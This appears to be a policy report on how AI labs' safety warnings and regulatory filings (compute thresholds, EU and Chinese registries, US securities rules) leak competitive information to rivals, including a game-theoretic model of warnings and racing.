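| Trigger | Public service that could influence opinion | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| When officials first hear | Before public launch | Often before training | Usually during internal use |
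| What officials receive | Documents and access to the model | Compute estimate and method | The company's own risk summaries |
| What the public receives | Name, company, place and number | Nothing yet | Risk report at release |

If the invented company from the earlier timetable were Chinese, it would not have to file anything when its board approved the training run in January 2027 or when its engineers began using the finished model in August. It would have to pass the review before its public launch in January 2028, and rivals could learn of the filing only after officials approved it. If the company had promised its competitors to slow down, it could break that promise for most of a year before anything appeared on a list.

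## What a safety warning reveals about progress

China's public lists reveal little about how good a model is, but a developer that warns the public about its own model can reveal a lot, even if it describes only the danger. Developers find dangerous abilities more often in their most advanced models, so a warning is also evidence of progress, and a competitor may respond by speeding up.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

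On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before similar models spread.

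*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute sees hacking skill emerging as a by-product of general progress across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A competitor could therefore have guessed from the warning alone that Anthropic had made a big advance in coding, though it didn't need to, because Anthropic also published the model's coding scores, which were the highest so far.

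OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview. A week after the announcement, OpenAI opened its own program for cyber defenders to thousands more people. But the program had existed since February, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention Anthropic. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, six weeks after its previous model. Fortune (2026) linked that pace to competition for business customers.

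Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's. GPT-5.5 came close in 16 days. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

Public records do not show whether the announcement changed any rival's schedule. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before April 7. It could have shortened the final tests, but there is no public evidence that it did.

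### A rumor about a mathematics prize

The evidence is better that OpenAI responded to a rumor about mathematics later that year. On September 1, its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumor and a sudden improvement in a model still in training inspired the company to try the model on all the open prize problems. AI agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started work.

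The rumor was at least partly wrong. OpenAI later traced it to the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and contacted them believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. They had instead solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI had heard about their method before it sent the decisive prompt. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before they released it.

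The episode shows that a company may redirect its efforts within hours or days when it hears that a rival is ahead, even if the news is exaggerated. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the rumor wasn't a safety warning, OpenAI says it kept its usual safeguards, and giving a model new problems is much easier than bringing forward a training run.

### Whether to warn

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that contains no information about capability, so a rival can infer the lab's progress only from the fact that the lab issued one.

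A lab tests its model and may find verifiable evidence of a danger. If it does, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning lets defenders repair the weakness, but preparing one takes resources, and the amount varies from lab to lab. The lab also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has a lead the rival could still close. The rival sees whether there is a warning and then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up its research, which Ding calls pursuit.

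In Ding's numerical example, labs find a danger in 20% of projects. Of those projects, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the others. Before any news, the rival therefore puts the chance that the lab is advanced at 22%. If it learned about a danger in a randomly chosen project, it would raise that estimate to 70%.

After a warning, the rival accelerates if its belief that the lab is advanced is above a threshold,

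u = (c + h − v_L) ÷ (v_H − v_L).

Here v_H is what the rival gains by accelerating against an advanced lab, v_L is what it gains against any other lab, c is what it ordinarily loses by accelerating, and h is the extra loss from accidents when the danger is real. With v_H = 10, v_L = 0 and c = h = 3, the threshold is 60%. Without the danger it would be 30%, so a warning gives the rival a reason to be cautious as well as a reason to hurry.

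The lab gains 4 from a public warning, partly because repairs make an accident less likely and partly from outside rewards. If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1, because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead. The costs of preparing a warning are spread evenly between 0 and 12. Among labs that have found a danger, this leads to the following choices:

| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Rival's belief that a lab that warns is advanced |
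|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 70% |
| 61% | 18% | 28% | 60% |
| 100% | 8% | 25% | 44% |

Only the middle row is stable. If the rival never accelerated, its belief after a warning would be 70% and it would want to accelerate. If it always did, so many advanced labs would stay silent that accelerating would no longer pay. At 60% it is indifferent, and it accelerates 60.6% of the time. (A real company wouldn't roll dice, but a lab may be unsure which way its rival will decide.)

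Advanced labs therefore stay silent more often than other labs with the same evidence. For example, a lab that would lose 3 by publishing a warning does so if it isn't advanced and stays silent if it is. The rival knows this, so it lowers its estimate of the progress that a voluntary warning implies, from 70% to 60%, without doubting the danger.

All this assumes the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced labs would have more reason to speak.

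### Rewards for speaking up

A government that wants more warnings could pay for them or offer legal protection to labs that give them. Favorable publicity is also a reward. In Ding's example, larger rewards have these effects:

| Outside reward | Projects that lead to a warning | Chance that the rival accelerates after one | Rival's belief after one | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
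|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 11% | 60% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.6% | 38% | 60% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4.2% | 61% | 60% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7.7% | 100% | 61% | +0.077 |

A larger reward persuades more of the advanced labs to warn, which would push the rival's belief above 60%. The rival then accelerates more often, which deters some of those labs and returns its belief to 60%. An official who counted the warnings and checked their quality would see more warnings from the same mix of labs, but might not notice that each one was now more likely to make the rival accelerate.

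The changes in risk are small. In this example, the chance of an accident without any warnings is 3.6%, and the best reward reduces it to about 3.56%.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when the lab gets no outside reward for them. The lab would also suffer from an accident, so it issues a warning only if the repairs prevent more harm than the rival's acceleration adds. Altman's remark about marketing matters because an outside reward can remove that guarantee. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts without ties to the companies are just as concerned. This is good evidence that the leaders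 are sincere, but leaders who sincerely fear their model can still publish a warning that they would have withheld without the publicity.

If labs get little or no reward for warning, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Everyone assumes that only an advanced lab would warn, so a warning would certainly provoke the rival. Ding thinks this equilibrium is fragile, because labs that aren't advanced have more to gain by warning.

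### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose a lab can also report to defenders in confidence. Ding assumes that the rival never sees such a report, but that it reaches fewer defenders and so is worth 3.75 to the lab instead of 4. When this channel is added to the example with a reward of 3.25, the chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning falls from 60.6% to 8.3%, while the rival's belief after the warning stays at 60%.

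If the rival accelerates after 8.3% of public warnings, an advanced lab does equally well by going public or reporting in confidence. Going public gains it an extra 0.25, but the expected loss from the rival accelerating is 8.3% of 3, which is also 0.25. If the rival accelerated more often, all the advanced labs would report in confidence, and the rival would have no reason to react to the remaining public warnings. If it accelerated less often, they would all go public, and the rival would want to accelerate every time.

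About a third of the advanced labs that report do so in confidence, while the other labs' reports all stay public. Advanced labs now report 31% of the dangers they find, up from 18%. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points, more than six times as much as before.

California's confidential incident reports look similar, but they go to a state office, so they would help in this way only if officials passed them to people who could fix the weakness.

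### When the law requires a report

If every lab has to report every danger publicly, the rival no longer has to discount a warning because the lab chose to give it. A report raises the rival's estimate from 22% to 70%, and the rival accelerates every time. As with the EU's notices, silence is also more informative than under voluntary reporting. It lowers the estimate to 10%, rather than 20%.

Ding doesn't calculate the accident risk under compulsory rules, but the same numbers can be applied to a law that every lab obeys:

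| Rule | Belief after a public report | Chance that the rival accelerates after one | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 60% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 60% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Compulsory and public | 70% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory and confidential | No public report | No public report | −0.40 |

Compulsory public reports do harm here because Ding assumes that, when there is a danger, acceleration adds 4 percentage points to accident risk and public repairs remove only 3. If repairs removed 5 points, the reports would reduce the risk even though the rival always accelerated. If the rival's threshold were above 70%, it wouldn't accelerate.

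The last row is probably too optimistic, because labs could report less by testing less, as they could under the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act. Ding acknowledges that mandatory rules could change which tests labs run, and suggests that an oversight body keep confidential records of mandatory tests. Comparing those records with the public warnings would show what labs choose to leave out.

### Leaks, doubts and other rivals

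In Ding's analysis, the confidential channel works well partly because Ding assumes it never leaks. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) advises the British and American AI safety institutes not to share test results from unreleased models with their foreign counterparts by default, because the results might leak to competitors. Leaked results could point competitors toward research they hadn't thought promising.

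In Ding's equilibrium, only advanced labs report in confidence, so a rival that saw a leaked report would be certain that the lab was ahead. If each report had a 10% chance of leaking, advanced labs would find confidential reporting less attractive, and the chance of acceleration after a public warning would rise from 8% to about 18%.

Ding also assumes that the lab can prove the danger, but Anthropic could only partly do so for Mythos Preview. When it announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the company couldn't safely describe them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes of some of their evidence, so that readers could later check that it had existed in April, and hired experts to review 198 of the model's reports by hand. The experts agreed exactly with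 the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides an outside check. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

Doubt about a warning would make rivals less likely to react. In Ding's example, a rival that accelerates after a randomly chosen warning gains 1 if the warning is true and loses 2 if there is no danger, so accelerating makes sense only if the rival thinks the warning is at least two-thirds likely to be true. But defenders might also ignore a doubtful warning, in which case it would do little good.

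If a developer has several rivals, one warning could make two of them accelerate because each expects the other to. Ding's model has only one rival, so it can't show this. It also can't represent a rival like Google, which received access to Mythos Preview itself for defensive work.

The biggest difference between the warnings in Ding's example and the Mythos announcement is that the warnings include no capability figures. If a warning also revealed whether the lab was advanced, the rival would accelerate whenever an advanced lab warned and ignore warnings from other labs. Advanced labs would then report only 8% of their dangers, instead of 18%. Overall accident risk would still fall by about 0.05 percentage points, twice as much as with warnings that didn't reveal whether the lab was advanced, because the other labs could warn without causing the rival to accelerate.

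## Combining disclosures with what is already public

A competitor that reads a company's safety warning or legal filing has already tried the company's released models, seen their test scores and probably estimated how many chips the company has. The document may add nothing to this, or it may supply the one number missing from a calculation.

### What rivals know without any law

Most of what AI companies know about each other comes from products. On the day a model goes on sale, competitors can buy access and run the same tests on it that they run on their own models. Comparing the results is the easiest way to learn that a rival is close in capability.

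Outsiders publish comparisons of models too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November 2026. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch also estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

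Computing power is harder to observe, but researchers can estimate it from chip sales, imports and company accounts. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database of more than 3,700 models.

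Engineers also carry information when they move between laboratories. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, though employees may not take trade secrets with them. Rumors spread too, but they can be wrong, as was the one that led OpenAI's agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems.

### Estimates of the lead

The best public estimates of leads compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, because the measured gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

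Open-weight models trail closed models by more in hacking than in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap in general capability of four months since January 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

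| Ability | Trailing model | Gap to released closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General, same index | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General, Epoch's index | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

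All these figures describe released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic did. According to 机器之心, the scores Kaplan published in December include 181.8 for an internal model from September, higher than the 179.4 scored by Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Someone who followed only the public indices in October would have underestimated Anthropic by at least one generation.

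The internal model from November scored 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. A rival could try to convert this lead into months, because Epoch AI equates its average four-month gap with 8 points on its own index, and Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch's. If a point represents the same amount of progress on both, Anthropic's best internal model is about three and a half months ahead of its best released one. This is a rough guess, but it shows that a rival can combine a company's figure with an outsider's conversion rate to estimate something neither published.

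To get from a public gap to a private one, a rival also needs to know how long each company holds a finished model before releasing it:

private gap = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

If the leader holds its models for 60 days before release and the follower holds its models for 20, a public gap of 64 days means a private gap of 104. No law requires companies to publish their holding times, but the date of the newest data in a European training summary sets an upper limit on the holding time, as it did for GPT-6 Astra.

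### A theory from secrecy law

American courts have argued for half a century about whether a government may keep a harmless fact secret because someone could combine it with other facts. The term "mosaic effect" comes from these cases and means that disclosures that are harmless alone can reveal something sensitive together.

In 1972 a federal appeals court had to decide how far the CIA could censor a book by a former employee, Victor Marchetti. The court thought judges were badly placed to tell which details mattered. It wrote that "what may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene. Later courts kept repeating these words, and emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes them from a 2010 decision. In 1978, in *Halkin v. Helms*, another appeals court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic.

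The Supreme Court repeated the Marchetti sentence in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask who had worked on the CIA's secret research into controlling human behavior. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. The agency could also withhold the names of many of their universities, because someone who knew the university might be able to identify the researcher.

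Just Security notes that the government used the argument more often after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2002 two appeals courts disagreed about whether it justified closing deportation hearings to the public. The court in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* accepted it, but the court in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* rejected it, partly because the government could use the same argument to close any hearing. A year later, in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice*, a third appeals court let the government withhold the names of hundreds of people it had detained. *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012) also covers the theory's use in state secrets cases and in cases where "war on terror" detainees challenged their imprisonment.

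David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, which Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* summarizes. Pozen accepted that the theory describes something real, but objected that agencies applied it too broadly and in ways nobody could disprove. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. Almost any fact might be the missing piece of some mosaic, and the agency won't describe the other pieces, since they may be secret too, so a judge has nothing to check. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly finds the theory uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument for something.

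Judges sometimes reject mosaic claims. In a 2005 interview with WNYC Studios, Pozen discussed a court that rejected one about search warrants under section 213 of the Patriot Act, which lets the police wait until after a search to tell the owner.

An AI company could use the same argument to withhold any line of a safety report, and critics could dismiss any redaction as an excuse. But much of what rivals want to know is numerical, so one can often calculate how much one more fact would help them.

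### One model, several documents

Suppose a rival wants to know how much compute went into a competitor's new model. From the model's speed and price, it guesses that the model has 200 to 400 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. (Many models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.) It also guesses that the model learned from 10 to 20 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives

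6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations at the low end, and

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 at the high end.

The rival now reads whatever official documents it can find. Some documents in the table don't exist yet, such as the European list of models, and the chip figures are invented.

| New information | Rival's estimate afterward (× 10^25) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 4.8 |
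| The model is on the EU list (above 10^25) | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Text data: "more than 10 trillion tokens" | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Text data: "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" | At most 2.4 |
| Below the American threshold of 10^26 | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| Above the American threshold of 10^26 | At least 10 |
| Training lasted 60 days | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| A securities filing shows a cluster of 10,000 chips | 1.2 to 4.8 |
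| The 60 days and the 10,000 chips together | 1.6 to 2.6 |

The European listing gives the rival no new information, because the rival's lowest estimate was already over the threshold. The rival also learns nothing new if the company ticks the top box for text. If the company ticked the middle box, that would halve the upper end of the rival's estimate, but only if the company didn't train on the same text more than once.

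An announcement that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train would surprise the rival and give it useful information. The rule of thumb covers only pretraining, while the American laws also count later stages. If the rival trusted its guesses about parameters and tokens, it would conclude that the company had spent more than half the operations on reinforcement learning and other later work, which California had not published and probably had not wanted to reveal.

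The last three rows show the mosaic effect most clearly. Neither the length of training nor the number of chips narrows a rival's estimate of compute on its own. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 30% to 50% of that speed, the two facts together give 1.6 to 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which shrinks the rival's range from fourfold to less than twofold. The rival could get the length of training from a dated EU listing and the date of the newest training data, and the number of chips from a filing that lawyers wrote for investors. An official who checked either document alone would have been right to approve it.

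The rival still has to assume that the company used the whole cluster for this one run. If half the chips were serving customers, the true figure is half the estimate.

### Brackets that nobody designed

Rivals can combine disclosures under different thresholds to narrow down a model's training compute. A model above Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the American 10^26 falls in a tenfold range. If a third government set a threshold of 3 × 10^25, the model would fall in a range that is only about threefold. Each government would have asked only a yes-or-no question, but together they would have created banded reporting, with boundaries wherever lawmakers happened to put them. Badly placed boundaries can make a rival speed up more often than exact figures would.

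People already reason like this. Kaplan's statement that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations compares a group of models with a single threshold. Within hours, a commenter replying to backslashN had started sorting the models. The commenter put Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the threshold and thought the statement was consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above it.

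Bracketing will cover more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed Europe's threshold by the end of 2028. Rivals will then learn little from seeing a company on one list, but a second list with a higher threshold would show them which of those companies had passed that one too.

Dates can also help a rival estimate a developer's schedule. If Europe listed new models promptly, a rival following the invented company from the earlier timetable would see a gap of about ten months between the European listing and the American report on December 1. The rival couldn't use that gap to predict the same model's release, because it could measure the gap only once the report was out. But after two or three models with similar gaps, it could use the next European listing to forecast the next release.

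The European training summary also shows how recent the training data is. If the company's newest data came from early July, a rival reading the summary after the release would know that the finished model had existed for five months at most. The summary is meant to help copyright holders, but it would also reveal part of what California keeps confidential in its summaries of internal use.

Lawmakers understandably miss this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to find models that deserve a closer look, first through a notice and then through tests. In its assessment, governments mostly use compute this way. For that purpose, a government has no reason to care which threshold other governments chose. Each government considers whether its own form exposes trade secrets, and only the developer filling in the forms sees all of them.

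### How outsiders get it wrong

The calculations above overstate how much rivals can work out. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and Kaplan made the same point that day. The outsiders did so despite having years of practice, public databases and a strong interest in being right.

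Spending is a poor guide to how much computation went into training a model. Suppose a rival starts from Anthropic's spending of $10 billion a quarter and assumes that an hour on a chip costs $2. If chips run at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, a quarter's spending buys 7.2 × 10^27 operations. If the rival guesses that a tenth of this went into one big training run, it gets 7.2 × 10^26. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a seventh of that to train. The rest of the money presumably paid for serving customers, experiments and other uses.

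The rule of thumb for pretraining has also become less reliable. Epoch AI says pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law, but developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and later training. If pretraining could be anywhere from 50% to 95% of the total, the rival's range of 1.2 to 4.8 × 10^25 widens to 1.3 to 9.6 × 10^25. Most of the documents in the table could not remove that much uncertainty.

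A rival may draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct number. 机器之心 describes a METR analysis that found OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while its capability scores have not sped up nearly as much. A rival that had only the losses would have been far too alarmed. Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. So if companies expect competitors to combine their disclosures, some may choose the figures with that in mind.

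These errors weaken the case for secrecy as well as the worry that rivals can combine disclosures to work out what a company hasn't published. When a company withholds a figure, rivals rely on their own estimates, and if those are too high, the true figure might reassure them. Still, McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's compute had a competitive downside, and said companies usually keep such numbers secret for that reason. A company is not a neutral judge of this, but here it was admitting a disadvantage to itself.

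### Coordinating the rules

Governments could make it harder for rivals to narrow down a figure by comparing reports if they used one template with the same thresholds and ranges, because a second report would then repeat the first. Anthropic's proposal would do part of this. According to IT之家, the company has recommended since June 2026 that the training-compute threshold for large American developers fall to 10^25 operations, which is also Europe's threshold. Regulators would see more models, and rivals would have one fewer threshold to use in estimating a model's compute.

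A common template would put every company on the same scale, which would help rivals see who is close. The current variety of forms makes that comparison hard. Agreeing on a template would also be slow, as would every later change to it. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a threshold that took two years to renegotiate would be out of date by a factor of 36.

Aligned dates would stop readers from learning anything from the order in which documents appear. If every government published on the same day each quarter, a rival couldn't tell an event in the first week from one in the last. But this would delay news by about six weeks on average, which hurts companies that need it promptly to pace each other. And if all developers' reports came out together, readers could easily rank the developers. It seems better to align the dates for each model separately, so that all the documents about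 it appear when it is released. That would keep rivals from learning about a model during its months of internal use, but it would also hide until release that a developer had pulled ahead.

The third option is for somebody to review documents together before anyone publishes them. This can leave readers trusting the reviewer instead of checking its work, as METR's recent work inside Anthropic shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could tell readers which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it published a table of what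 it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A government office that did this for every developer would hold all their secrets in one place, so a single leak would be much worse. It would also face the problem Pozen described, since a cautious official can always imagine a rival who lacks only the fact in question. Lawmakers could limit this problem by making the office record, for each fact it withholds, which public facts a rival would combine it with and how much that would narrow the rival's estimate. The office would immediately clear "more than 10 trillion tokens" for publication, but not a training start date if the company had already told its investors the size of the cluster.

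## Securities and patent rules on when rivals may learn

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors a good deal about its business, and its competitors can read all of it. American regulators have had to manage that conflict since the 1930s. Patent law handles a similar conflict with a fixed delay of 18 months before applications are published. Both sets of rules are old enough for economists to have measured some of their effects, which nobody can yet do for the AI laws. They also now apply directly to AI, because two frontier developers filed to sell shares in 2026.

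### What investors would want to know

US securities law mostly requires companies to disclose what is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder might consider it important. The Supreme Court worried that this lower standard would lead nervous managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

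It is harder to judge whether an uncertain event is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Supreme Court rejected the rule that talks become material only once the two sides agree on a price. It told judges to consider both the probability of an event and its magnitude, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would be big enough.

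But a company doesn't have to publish every material fact at once. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading," the Court wrote in *Basic*. A company has that duty when a report requires the information, when it sells shares, or when its earlier statements would mislead people without the information.

The probability test comes from an earlier case involving competitors. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into a rich body of ore in Ontario. It said nothing until the following April, while it bought the surrounding land. In 1968 an appeals court accepted this delay because the company had a good business reason for it, but found that the insiders who bought shares in the meantime had broken the law.

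### An unreleased model under the Basic test

Suppose the invented company from the earlier timetable is publicly traded and earns $10 billion a year, and its new model would add $5 billion a year if it succeeded. The chance of success rises as the work proceeds. The last column shows the same model at a company that earns $400 billion a year.

| Stage | Chance of success | Expected extra revenue | Share of $10 billion | Share of $400 billion |
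|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves the plan | 10% | $0.5 billion | 5% | 0.1% |
| Training ends | 30% | $1.5 billion | 15% | 0.4% |
| Strong results in internal use | 60% | $3 billion | 30% | 0.8% |

Accountants often treat 5% as a rough line for materiality, though the SEC, the agency that enforces securities law, has warned them not to rely on any single percentage. By that rough line, the model is arguably material to the smaller company as soon as the board approves the plan, when it is still only a budget. It might never become material to the larger one. (The Court described a balance, not a formula, so a judge wouldn't simply multiply.)

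Even at 60%, the smaller company can usually stay silent about the model. Its executives can't trade on the news, and the company can't sell new shares without disclosing it. It also can't tell a reporter that it has nothing new coming. It can say "no comment", which the Court in *Basic* treated as generally equivalent to silence, but it should give that answer every time. If it answered freely whenever it had no new model, rivals could infer from a refusal that it had one.

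The company's regular reports must also discuss known trends reasonably likely to affect its results. A model with a 60% chance of raising revenue by half probably qualifies. The company could perhaps satisfy the rule with a paragraph saying that it is investing heavily in new models, without giving a model's name, release date or test scores.

### Why danger can be immaterial

Suppose the model also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that costs the public $100 billion, and the company is worth $50 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so this risk lowers the expected value of their investment by at most 0.1%. A reasonable investor might well ignore a risk that a safety official would want to know about immediately.

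Investors also care a lot about some things that endanger nobody, like a price cut or an expensive lease. A danger can become material through its legal costs. Particle News reports that SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, told investors that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its Grok chatbot create greater legal and reputational risk. SpaceX had set aside about $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, including some over sexualized images.

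A company's prospectus must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, whatever the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. That requirement governs how its directors make decisions and doesn't change the disclosure test.

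### When the reports are due

Large listed companies must file an annual report within 60 days after the year ends and a quarterly report within 40 days after each of the first three quarters. Smaller ones get a little longer. Companies must also file a separate report within four business days of certain events, including a change of chief executive, a bankruptcy and a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, but finishing a new AI model is not one of them.

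A listed company must report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, and it must decide without unreasonable delay. In the earlier timetable, an intruder copied the weights of an unreleased model on November 15, 2027, and no state law required a report because nobody was hurt. If the company were listed and decided on November 18 that the theft was material, it would have to publish a report by November 24 describing the nature, scope and timing of the attack. Rivals might then learn about the model from a securities filing a week before its first customers got access on December 1. The US attorney general can postpone such a report if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

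Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, stops companies from giving material news to favored investors first. If an executive deliberately tells a fund manager that the next model has beaten every competitor, the company must tell everyone at the same time. If the executive reveals it by accident, the company has about a day to do so. So a company can't reassure its shareholders about its position without also informing its rivals, unless the shareholders agree to keep the news confidential. The rule doesn't cover conversations with a regulator or direct talks between two developers that want to match each other's pace, though antitrust law might restrict those talks between developers.

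Companies must also publish their most important contracts. Since 2019 they have been able to black out terms without asking the SEC first, though the SEC can ask to see the complete contract. At first the test was whether publication would probably cause competitive harm. Now the terms need only be of a kind that the company treats as confidential, but they must still be immaterial, so a company can't hide a term that matters to investors, however useful it would be to a rival. California's AI law, by contrast, lets developers redact trade secrets even from the passages that matter most.

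### The proposal to report twice a year

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of quarterly reports, in addition to the annual report (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The half-yearly report would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, and an outside accountant would review the figures but not audit them (Orrick, 2026). The SEC also asked whether to limit the option to small or newly listed companies (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

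Quarterly reports have been compulsory for more than half a century. President Trump called for an end to the requirement, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, promised to move fast, but such rules usually take 18 months to two years to complete, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports*. Groups representing investment advisers and analysts objected that letting companies report semiannually would widen information gaps, Almazora (2026) reported in July in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. The public submitted more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a page by Keep It Quarterly, which campaigns against the change. The change was still a proposal in August, when the campaigners expected the SEC to go ahead with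 it.

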